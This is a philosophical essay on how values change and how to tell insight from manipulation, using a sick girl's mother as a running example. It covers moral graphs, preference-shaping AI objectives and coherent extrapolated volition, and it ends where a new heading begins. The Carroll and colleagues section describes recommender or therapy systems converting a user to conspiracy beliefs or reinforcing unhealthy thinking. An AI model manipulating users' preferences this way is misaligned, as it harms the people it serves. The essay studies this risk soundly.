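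Chatbots can also be unreliable when nobody has told them to persuade. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four AI models often changed their moral verdicts when a story was told from a different point of view. The verdicts reversed even more often when the researchers changed how they asked for them, such as whether the verdict had to come before or after the explanation. If the girl's mother asked a chatbot for advice, the answer might depend on whether she told the story from her own point of view or her daughter's.

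### Judging which value is wiser

In these experiments, nobody asked the participants whether their new values were better than their old ones. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method, centered on a similar comparison, for finding values to use in training AI models. The method draws on a theory of moral learning. As Meaning Labs summarizes it, people live by a working set of values, sometimes find it inadequate in a difficult situation, and eventually replace it with values they recognize as an improvement.

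Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where doing so is part of living well and not just a means to something else. A chatbot interviews each participant to identify these things. For example, participants considered how an AI should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A participant who starts with the slogan "pro-choice" might turn out to value looking for ways to let her decide without imposing an agenda. Another who believes in following religious leaders might turn out to value helping her find people with more life experience. An adviser could do both, even though the original positions seem opposed.

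One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what really mattered about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. The girl's mother might first think that she must always fight for her daughter's life. She might then realize that fighting mattered to her because it was a way of never abandoning her daughter, and that she can stand by her daughter whether or not treatment continues.

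To collect such comparisons, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network is called a moral graph. The researchers ranked the values in it with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. If one participant thinks value A is wiser than value B, and another thinks value C is wiser than A, C also gets some credit from the first participant's judgment.

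In a trial, 500 people each considered one of three questions, about abortion, a disobedient child or the weapons used in the January 6 riot. The participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation, and they typically took 15 minutes. Their answers produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, like the traveler's circular preferences among three cities. The researchers ignored the arrows in the cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. About 70% said they learned something about other people's values.

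Some evidence also suggests that the method favors people with relevant experience. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. If experience teaches people what to value, this counts in the method's favor. But the evidence concerns a single value, which came up in only 22% of those interviews.

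The participants' judgments are still just opinions about which value is wiser. They could answer only yes, no or not sure, and GPT-4 wrote the reasons for each change, with instructions to make it look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A harder test would give other participants an equally convincing story in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value back to the old one. If they approved of that change too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

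Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may bias the results, and suggest replacing its stories with accounts of real changes from users' conversations. Those accounts would at least come from people who had lived by both values, though such people may prefer to believe they have grown wiser. In 2024 the researchers were also training a model on a new, larger graph.

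## Telling insight from manipulation

People who have grown wiser usually approve of how they have changed, but so do many people who have joined a cult. Anyone who lets experience or argument change her values therefore needs a way to decide which changes to reject, and she can't rely only on whether she approves of them afterward.

Carlsmith gives two cases in which insight is hard to tell from manipulation. One is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He could see the book as brainwashing or as a glimpse of a more compelling way to live, and he knows that he would choose the second description once he had read it. The other is an experience machine that gives its users bliss. They come to regard time in the machine as the highest good because it sends their brains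 such strong reward signals. But travel, good food and romantic love also change what people value by rewarding them. Someone who now puts other things ahead of pleasure can't easily say whether the machine would addict her or show her how good its bliss really is.

If an orator convinces someone that two plus two is five, other people can check the sum. A moral realist thinks egoism is also either correct or mistaken, though it is harder to check. An anti-realist has no independent fact to check against, so she has to judge a change in values by how it happened or who approves of it.

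### Influence that would work for any message

One sign of manipulation is that the same technique would have worked for any conclusion. Carlsmith mentions an orator, or a pattern of pixels, that could convince people of anything. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, since it could make people's moral judgments either stricter or more lenient.

Some attachments that hardly anyone would want to give up also fail this test. A woman who loves her hometown, for example, would have loved a different town if she had grown up there. The egoist novel passes, because it converts people by what it says and would not have the same effect with a different message. Realists can at least explain why the test matters, since a technique that can instill any belief is no guide to the truth. Carlsmith points out that anti-realists cannot give this explanation.

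### Approval before and after the change

Perhaps the person's earlier self should decide whether a change is insight or manipulation. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that for any process that seems to undermine self-government, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him. His agreement distinguishes him from someone a hypnotist secretly conditions to buy a certain brand.

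Relying on his earlier self's judgment would also protect the altruist from the novel. But an egoist could use the same test to refuse a novel that reliably made its readers kinder, so the test favors whichever values a person had first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that tries to satisfy the preferences he starts with. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The test also works badly for aspirants, who cannot fully approve in advance of a value they do not yet understand.

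After a person's values change, they know more about the result than they did before. People who leave a cult and look back with horror at what it taught them have good evidence that something went wrong. But thorough manipulation leaves no regret. *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* (De Marco, 2021) describes two fathers from the philosopher Alfred Mele's work. Pat felt guilty about being a mediocre father and spent years becoming a better one. Paul was content to be selfish until a team of scientists implanted Pat's values in him overnight and erased the values that competed with them. He wakes up surprised to care so much about his daughter and so little about the new car he wanted. After careful reflection, he concludes that he has grown tired of his selfish ways, and he wholeheartedly embraces his new values. Each man then takes out a loan for his daughter's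 first year of college.

Many people think that only Pat deserves credit for the loan, although Paul approves of his own values just as sincerely. Historical theories of responsibility explain the difference by how each man came to have his values. On one version, the scientists bypassed Paul's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain his values, whereas Pat used those capacities for years. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that such theories do not require a manipulator, so a brain tumor could in principle undermine a value in the same way. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) discusses Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman's attempt to apply a historical theory to patients who have had deep brain stimulation.

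De Marco adds a third father, Matt, who has worked as hard as Pat to become a good parent but still has some selfish values. The scientists erase his parental values and implant nothing. He then borrows money for a new car instead of his daughter's education, acting on values he already had. De Marco concludes that historical theories should consider changes in the relative strength of a person's values as well as the addition of new ones. This seems right, and it matters outside science fiction. A hospital could steer the girl's mother without giving her any new concern, by keeping her from thinking about the isolation room.

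None of this helps with the egoist novel. Its readers can assess every page, so the book need not bypass anything.

### Knowing where a value came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as concerning the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. Christman judges a desire by how it developed, and *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes his three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception. Paul fails the first condition if he would have resisted the scientists had he been awake.

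Robert Young had proposed a simpler test, based on whether someone still identifies with a desire after learning what caused it. This gets many ordinary cases right. The woman in Carlsmith's list who took up a cause to impress a friend would drop it if she knew that was why, while people usually still love their hometown after realizing they could have loved another town as much. But Christman objects that conditioning might be so strong that its victim still identifies with the desire even when she knows its source. His own second condition would exclude her. However, applying it requires deciding which influences inhibit reflection and which inform it, and this is why the experience machine is a difficult case.

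Christman's first condition also does not settle which of the altruist's possible reactions to the novel counts. He will resist if he hears about its effects beforehand, but if he reads it attentively without knowing them, he may find each chapter convincing and resist nothing.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) calls an influence covert if it must stay hidden from the person to explain the result. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience then want ice cream and think they want it for its own virtues. If they learn about the advertisements, they may find other reasons to want it, or they may reject the desire and experience it as an unwanted craving. Either way, the old explanation no longer holds. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because the person is not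 deciding for herself what is valuable.

Colburn claims that people must be free of covert influence to be independent, but leaves open whether this is enough. His account sensibly doesn't require them to know the causes of all their desires. A scientist can be independent even if she has never asked herself why she devotes her life to curing cancer. But the novel and the machine can both influence a person openly, so both can meet this condition.

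### Wanting only what one can get

People's circumstances can also influence them without their noticing. Jon Elster's main example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this "adaptive preference formation" and thought it undermined autonomy, unlike "character planning", in which someone knowingly adjusts her wishes to what is possible.

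Insight and manipulation are hard to tell apart, because in both cases the person ends up wanting what she can have. As Colburn reads him, Elster suggests three differences, and none of them works. He calls the fox's change of mind about the grapes "purely causal", but character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her desires, has causes too. He says that the fox adapts unconsciously, but so does anyone who gets hungry or sleepy. He also says that character planning follows a person's desires about her desires. But the oppressed wife in Marilyn Friedman's example wants so much to be obedient that she unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes, and if her society offers independent women few options, her desire for obedience may itself be a case of sour grapes.

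Colburn's idea of covert influence better distinguishes sour grapes from deliberate character planning. The fox could not sincerely say that he stopped wanting the grapes because of their taste if he knew that he stopped because he couldn't reach them. Someone who plans her character knows why she is doing it, and the plan works despite that knowledge.

Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object to adaptive preferences for a different reason. They think these preferences lead people away from objective goods and impede progress in developing countries. This objection could apply even to a woman who knowingly teaches herself to be content without schooling. It may well be correct, but she can't use it to test her own preferences unless she already knows what is good. A theory about how preferences are formed may rule out some of the same preferences without requiring that knowledge. The Stanford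 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that theories like Christman's and Mele's set demanding conditions for endorsement, and that it is unclear whether victims of oppression meet them.

The girl's mother may face a milder version of the problem. Suppose the doctors tell her that a second transplant is impossible, and soon afterward she stops believing that extra months of life are worth having. She may now see the matter more clearly, or she may be protecting herself from disappointment. She could ask herself whether she would still hold her new view if the hospital offered the transplant tomorrow.

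### Being able to change one's mind again

Nora Ammann tries to say what makes a change of values legitimate without judging the resulting values. Two of her examples are people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks and gradually learns to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to stop. Ammann therefore asks how far a person directs the process herself, and whether she can slow it, stop it or change its course.

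Finley is a harder case. A recommendation system shows them one video about jazz after another until they become obsessed. They had no prior interest in jazz, and the company's commercial interests helped determine what they saw, but nobody coerced them. Ammann finds the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and offers her standard as a starting point.

This is probably the most useful of the tests for someone uncertain of her values, because she does not have to trust either her earlier values or her later ones, and she can still correct a mistake. But some good changes are impossible to stop halfway. One of Ammann's readers compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle would be dangerous. Ammann also concedes that her standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. She accepts this because she thinks that giving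 up the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

The novel is also a problem for this test. Its reader can still read other books and argue with his friends, so he passes if the test requires only that. A stricter test would require him to still take arguments for altruism seriously. He might fail it, but so would many people whose firm moral views did not come from manipulation.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that shielded everyone's present values from all influence would prevent legitimate changes as well as illegitimate ones.

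### Systems that shape the preferences they serve

Carroll and colleagues studied this problem mathematically. Designers often represent an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards according to a fixed rule. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the rule represents how a person currently evaluates the system's actions, and those actions can change the rule.

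In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him, he will become a believer and want more. He values the first exposure at −100 by his original standards and each later one at 100 by his new standards, so three rounds total 100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two rounds. No policy is best by both standards, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, and the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing.

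In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate a poet's life. The table shows how eight possible objectives for such an assistant can go wrong.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
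| Her final preferences, applied to everything that came before | Any change counts as good if she ends up approving of it |
| Her initial preferences | They become locked in, or Derek becomes a miserable poet |
| The preferences she would have had at each moment without the system | The system cannot help her improve on them, and Derek may still become a poet |
| Her preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
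| Her preferences about the next step only | The system may offer clickbait, which she enjoys now and regrets later |
| One set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her for the worse |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies, as in Bob's case |

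Choosing an objective means choosing whose approval counts, and we can't derive that choice from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same structure can reverse people's judgment. For example, if the system got Bob to take up a sport that he dreads but would come to love, the numbers could be identical, but most people would welcome the influence. A rule based only on how each version of Bob scores each action can't distinguish the two stories.

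The model leaves out much of what tests like Ammann's rely on, so this result does not refute them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a person in their model can't directly express preferences about how her preferences change. A richer model might let Bob object to being converted while accepting persuasion about sport.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the most cautious rule in the table would usually recommend doing nothing. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's wellbeing within several limits. It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values, or leave her regretting the result. It must not move her preferences too far or too fast from some baseline, such as what they would have been without the system. It must not add factual errors to the beliefs that shape her preferences. The less certain it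 is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Combining tests makes sense because they fail in different cases. Paul has no regrets, but his values changed so much overnight that the change would exceed almost any limit on speed. The egoist novel introduces no false beliefs and leaves no regret, so detecting its manipulation would depend on the limit on how far people may change. Setting that limit requires a value judgment, and so does choosing the baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would have been without the system is inadequate when their existing preferences do harm, as in addiction. An addict may need to change a great deal, and quickly.

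## What clarifying one's values is worth, and when to stop

The sick girl's mother could keep talking to nurses, visiting other families and thinking for as long as the hospital lets her. Each extra day may improve her decision, but her daughter spends that day waiting. To judge whether another day is worth it, the mother needs some idea of how much she can expect to gain. Decision theorists have long had a way to estimate the expected gain from learning facts, and London and Mohseni have extended it to clarifying values.

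### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey did so in an unpublished note.

Suppose a harmless test would show whether a second transplant would work. The mother thinks there is a 40% chance that it would. She rates a successful transplant at 10, a failed one at −5 and going home without one at 2. Without the test, the transplant has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1, so she should take her daughter home. If she waits for the test, she can choose the transplant after good news and go home after bad news. That has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so the test is worth 5.2 − 2 =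 3.2 to her.

The general proof, as Skyrms sets it out in *The Value of Knowledge*, works the same way. Someone who waits for the test result can pick the best act for that result, while someone who decides now has to pick a single act to cover all the possible results. The person who waits could still pick that same act whatever the result, so waiting can't be worse on average, and it is better if some possible result would change her choice.

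The proof assumes that gathering information does not change what is at stake. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier. Pruss (2026) gives a less extreme case, in which starting a car to learn something uses gasoline and makes a bet less favorable.

The person must also expect to learn from the evidence and act sensibly on it. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better to decide without the experiment.

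Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for someone who is only going to think, without gathering outside evidence. She has to trust the process, which here means that her current confidence that the transplant would work, given that thinking will leave her 80% confident of it, is also 80%. The same must hold for every other probability she might reach.

### A counterpart for values

London and Mohseni start from a person who has described her options only roughly. In value refinement, she takes an option, distinguishes ways of carrying it out that she had not considered, and rates each one. The mother might divide "take her home" into "take her home with a nurse at night" and "take her home without one". Two versions are enough for the theory, since she can divide again to get more.

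She can't know beforehand what she will find, but London and Mohseni place two conditions on what she expects. They call the first the refinement reflection principle:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

U₀(A) is her rating of act A today, and u₁ and u₂ are the ratings she will give its two versions. If she chose A without specifying a version, she would carry out the first with probability q. E means the average over everything she thinks refinement might reveal. So her rating today must equal the rating she expects to give the same act after thinking about it more carefully.

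The other condition, refinement uncertainty, is that she sees some chance that the two versions will differ in value. Both versions must also be possible, so q is between 0 and 1. The proof takes five steps.

1. Let A be the act she now rates highest. If she chooses it as it stands, she gets a mixture of its versions, worth q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂.
2. If she refines A first, she can choose the better version, worth whichever of u₁ and u₂ is larger.
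3. The larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and it is above that average if they differ.
4. She sees some chance that they differ, so she expects the better version to be worth more than the mixture.
5. By the reflection principle, she expects the mixture to be worth exactly what she now thinks A is worth. So she expects her best option after refinement to be worth more than her best option now.

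Suppose the mother rates going home at 10 and staying in the hospital at 9. She thinks refinement has a 50% chance of changing nothing and a 50% chance of revealing that going home is worth either 14 or 6, with each equally likely.

| What refinement reveals | Chance | Going home, version unspecified | Best option after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 with a night nurse, 6 without | 1/2 | 10 | 14 |
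| Average | | 10 | **12** |

Refining has an expected gain of 2. The theorem guarantees a gain only if she refines the act she currently rates highest. If she instead refined the option of staying in the hospital and found versions worth 9.5 and 8.5, she would still go home and gain nothing.

London and Mohseni conclude that a rational person should "refine, then maximize." This is sound advice when the details of an option are hard to change later. But their calculation compares refining those details now with leaving them to chance, and omits refining them after the choice is made. A mother who takes her daughter home today can usually still hire a nurse tomorrow, so she can get much of the gain without delaying her decision. She has more reason to think before choosing a transplant, because she can't undo it.

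### Why the result of reflection should be unpredictable

The reflection principle may look too strict, since people often expect to change their minds. The best argument for it comes from work on awareness growth, or coming to consider possibilities one had left out. Richard Bradley modeled this in 2017 as either dividing a known possibility or adding a new one, with the old possibilities keeping their relative probabilities.

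Steele and Stefánsson reject that as a general rule in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They imagine someone deciding whether to go to the beach who has thought only of sun and cloud but suspects she has missed some other kind of weather. She gives sun and cloud a probability of 40% each and leaves 20% for whatever she has missed. She might expect that, once she thinks of it, she is equally likely to give sun 60% and cloud 20% or the reverse. She is then certain that the ratio of sun to cloud will change, but her expected probability for each is still 40%.

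Steele and Stefánsson think this is rational, but they object to someone who expects her confidence to change on average. If she expects to be less confident that it will be sunny once she knows what she missed, she should be less confident now, because she has no reason to distrust someone exactly like her who is aware of more.

They apply the same reasoning to preferences. Suppose she prefers the beach but predicts that greater awareness alone would make her prefer to stay home. She should then be willing to pay something today to prevent herself from staying home later. That amounts to paying to act on a poorer understanding of her options, which seems irrational. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." Similarly, if the mother is sure that another week of thought would turn her against the transplant, she can turn against it today and save the week.

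*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) defends a related principle, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory, developed by Richard Jeffrey, violates this principle. The theory rates an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem also fails under this theory. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that a man would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. If the man follows evidential decision theory, he will take only the closed box. But he would refuse a free look inside first, because he knows that after looking he would take both the box and the $1,000, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty.

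London and Mohseni also use Jeffrey's framework. Their theorem holds there because they assume the reflection principle outright, so someone who rejects the principle can reject the theorem.

Thinking of new possibilities (awareness) is also different from collecting facts about familiar ones (information). *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) finds that the two values add up to a constant, so the more a person stands to gain from awareness, the less she stands to gain from information. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) finds that information can even harm someone who is unaware of some possibilities, because she may misinterpret what she learns. The mother who has never thought about the isolation room might treat a good test result as settling the matter.

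### When to stop

Even if every refinement of a person's values has a positive expected gain, it does not follow that she should keep refining them forever. Skyrms describes a person who can always get more free information and postpone her decision. If she accepts the information every time, she never acts. Good's theorem does not support this policy, because it compares deciding now with deciding later, and she never decides.

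In practice, thinking takes time and effort. London and Mohseni suppose that each round of refinement uses time and effort of the same value, and that the expected gains shrink toward zero as a person uses up the most valuable distinctions. She should then continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least that value. For example, if the time and effort for each round are worth 1, and successive expected gains are 2, 1.2 and 0.7, she should stop after the second round.

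| Round | Expected gain | Cost | Total net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | **1.2** |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |

She should stop after two rounds, with a net gain of 1.2. If each round cost more than 2, she should not start.

The rule works only if each round gains less than the one before. The mother's first conversation might teach her little except whom to ask next. Suppose that conversation is worth 0.3, the one it leads to is worth 3, and the drawbacks of each amount to 1. If she looked only one round ahead, she would never begin, although the two together have a net gain of 1.3. Skyrms's advice to evaluate a whole strategy of deliberation, rather than one step at a time, handles this case better.

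The loss from waiting may also vary. The girl loses little by waiting a day while she is comfortable, but a great deal if the transplant will soon become impossible. London and Mohseni leave unpredictable losses to future work. Skyrms suggests, among other things, a time limit with a default, which needs no precise estimates. The mother could give herself until Friday and decide now what she will do if she is still unsure then.

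### Conflicts that need no weighing

So far the mother has had a single rating for each option. Suppose she is deciding what to tell her own mother, who is frail and has asked how the girl is doing. She cares about both honesty and kindness but can't say how to weigh one against the other. She rates telling the truth at 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and saying all is well at 2 and 6. If kindness has weight w and honesty 1 − w, the truth scores 8 − 5w and the reassuring lie scores 2 + 4w. She should tell the truth if w is below 2/3, but she doesn't know w.

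In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argues that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values, and that a rational choice need only be "admissible", not optimal. He rejects decision theorists' usual assumption that a person has a single ranking of her options, even if she has trouble finding it. His chapter *Value Structures* treats a value commitment as a constraint on how a person may rank her options. For example, if Jones owes Smith money and is committed to paying his debts, he must rank paying by cash and paying by check above not paying, but his commitment leaves open which of the two is better.

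When commitments conflict, Levi asks the person to consider every weighted average of them. Roughly, an act is admissible if it ranks first under at least one of these weightings. For the mother, both telling the truth and lying are admissible. She can use a further value to choose between them, such as how her decision would affect the rest of the family.

London and Mohseni suggest refining the options before looking for weights. The mother has not yet thought about how she would tell the truth.

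| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Say that all is well | 2 | 6 |
| Tell the truth, manner unspecified | 8 | 3 |
| Tell the truth by telephone | 7 | −1 |
| Tell the truth in person, with time to talk | **9** | **7** |

If the two ways of telling the truth are equally likely, their average ratings are 8 and 3, as before. But telling her in person is better on both honesty and kindness than every other option, so the mother can choose it whatever w is. This also helps someone who thinks trading one value for the other would be wrong, since she no longer has to.

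But if the visit had scored only 5 for kindness and the telephone call 1, the average would be the same and the conflict would remain. London and Mohseni prove only that a person has some chance of finding an option that is best for both values, provided she already thinks this is possible. This adds little to the assumption, and the chance could be tiny. There may be no way for a second transplant to give the girl more time without more pain.

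Levi's account is most useful in these cases because it lets the mother act without pretending to have resolved the conflict. London and Mohseni contrast his view of inquiry, as a search for weights among fixed values, with their own, in which the values can change. The contrast may be too sharp, because Levi's chapter *Conflict and Inquiry* discusses Dewey's view that conflict leads people to revise their commitments, and the mother's concern for honesty and kindness in the example stays the same while she learns how each option bears on it.

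Unresolved values also weaken the case for gathering evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, under plausible theories of how they should choose. The reflection principle also lacks a starting value if the mother has no definite rating for extra months of life in pain.

### Two people and one orange

Refinement can also help when two people's values conflict. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. They can share it or fight over it, and whatever one gains, the other seems to lose. Then they consider different ways to share it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. They would both rather divide it that way than cut it in half.

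London and Mohseni measure the gain with John Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. If each would have nothing without an agreement, splitting everything evenly gives each a payoff of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. If the arborist puts 80% of the weight on the seeds and 20% on the rind, and the baker does the opposite, giving each the preferred part raises both payoffs to 0.8 and the product to 0.64. If each cares about only one part, both get 1, twice as much as from the even split. If their weights are identical, they gain nothing over the even split.

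The proof relies on the claim that nobody's payoff under Nash's solution falls when new agreements become possible, which is not true in general. If the best agreement gives two people 7.5 each, and a new one would give the first person 10 and the second 7, Nash's solution can move to the new agreement because 10 × 7 is more than 7.5 × 7.5, leaving the second person worse off. London and Mohseni's conclusion about average gains still seems right for people in symmetrical positions. When their payoffs start out equal, the product of the payoffs can't rise unless the total does, and each person is equally likely to get the larger share.

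London and Mohseni also consider conflicts in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Good's guarantee can fail between opponents, because one may respond to what the other has learned. But if one of them refines an act, both may prefer the same version. London and Mohseni prove that this possibility raises the expected total payoff above zero, if the two settle on the stable outcome that is best for them jointly. They exclude games like chess and poker, whose rules guarantee that any gain is someone else's loss. One of the two could still end up worse off, because the result concerns only the total. It also assumes that both know what refinement might reveal, which may not hold if the baker hides his interest in the rind to get a better deal.

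### When a later rating deserves no trust

London and Mohseni set aside transformative experiences and consider only people who are clarifying what they already endorse. Steele and Stefánsson similarly exclude mind-altering drugs and changes in a person's fundamental values. These exclusions matter because someone who expects an influence to corrupt her should not defer to her future self.

Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. He does not take this as a reason to think them safer now, so he arranges not to hear the song, or not to be able to act on it if he does. The altruist who could read the egoist novel is in a similar position. Suppose he now rates giving his money away at 10 and spending it on himself at 4, and expects the novel to change these ratings to 2 and 12. After reading it he would spend the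 money on himself, which is a loss of 6 by his present values, even though the rating of his best option would have risen from 10 to 12. The reflection principle fails here, so the theorem gives him no reason to read the book.

The principle does not exclude influences that are equally likely to push in either direction. Suppose going home with a night nurse and going home without one are equally good by the mother's values, at 10 each. She will rate one at 14 and the other at 6, depending on whether she has had coffee. If she is equally likely to have had coffee or not, her expected rating for each plan is still 10, so both of London and Mohseni's conditions hold. The theorem then implies an expected gain of 4, although the two plans are equally good.

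Skyrms's condition for beliefs is stricter, and a similar condition for values would solve this problem. The mother would have to rate the night nurse at 14 now, on the supposition that she will later rate it at 14. She would not if she knew that only the coffee had caused the later rating. She may not know what is influencing her, but she can rate the two plans again on another day without looking at her earlier numbers. If the plan with the nurse no longer comes out ahead, the 14 was probably due to something particular to the day she chose it.

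## Predicting the wishes of an idealized self

If the girl's mother has to decide by Friday, she can't reflect for ten years first. But someone who understood her mind well enough might predict what she would conclude after ten years, much as an engineer can calculate what load would break a bridge without breaking it. She could then use that prediction to decide by Friday.

The most detailed proposals of this kind come from AI researchers, who wanted to give powerful machines good goals and doubted that anyone could write out everything people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the alternative "indirect normativity". EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a short reference entry, defines it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. These proposals have to be more specific than ideal-adviser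 theories, in which philosophers can leave the adviser vague, because a computer needs instructions on whose mind to start from, how to improve it and what to do if the improved minds disagree.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

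Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should work out the volition of humanity and act on it. The system would model the minds of everyone alive, in as much detail as it needed, and predict how their wishes would change under four improvements.

| Improvement | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|
| Knowing more | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B |
| Thinking faster, or better | Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see a much simpler way |
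| Being more the people we wish we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing; with less hatred, he would be horrified at the idea |
| Having grown up further together | People develop by dealing with one another, not alone in a padded cell |

The third improvement gives a person's desires about her desires some influence over her other desires. The man who is ashamed of wanting to paint shows why this is risky. If the system first makes him more like the person he wishes he were, he loses the desire to paint. If it first shows him where his shame came from, he may lose the shame instead. Yudkowsky recognized that what we want to want might change if we knew more. He would let the system try a different order of evaluation if the first gave no coherent answer, but in the painter's case both orders give coherent answers.

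Since the system is only predicting, it also has to track how much trust each prediction deserves. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the mother would refuse a second transplant after ten years of thought. Yudkowsky calls this uncertainty "spread". If she would regret either choice, her volition contains "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to her now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find her own volition incomprehensible, as Joe found galaxy Joe's mirror-like machines.

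Yudkowsky thought people should extrapolate one another's wishes only slightly beyond what each person says they want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people are bad at such predictions and too eager to interfere in others' lives for their own good. Doctors who overruled the mother on the grounds that a wiser version of her would agree with them would be extrapolating too far.

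Predicting what her daughter would want is even harder. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan for becoming an adult. Giving a baby more knowledge and intelligence, without the usual influence of genes and parents, might produce a strange super-infant. A three-year-old has more wishes, but someone still has to choose what kind of growing up to predict for her.

### What the prediction could gain

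Yudkowsky thought that programmers who wrote their favorite moral principles into a powerful machine would make their own mistakes permanent. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some current practice may look as bad to our descendants. If people would reject that practice after learning and thinking more, a system that predicted their idealized wishes could act on that now. Nobody would have to name the practice or list human values beforehand.

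People who disagree about values might also agree on the procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement, compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to settle it by experiment. The comparison suits moral realists best, because an electron has a mass whatever the scientists think. If there is no such fact about values, two people who endorse the same procedure may get different answers, and one of them may later regret agreeing to it.

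### Combining the answers

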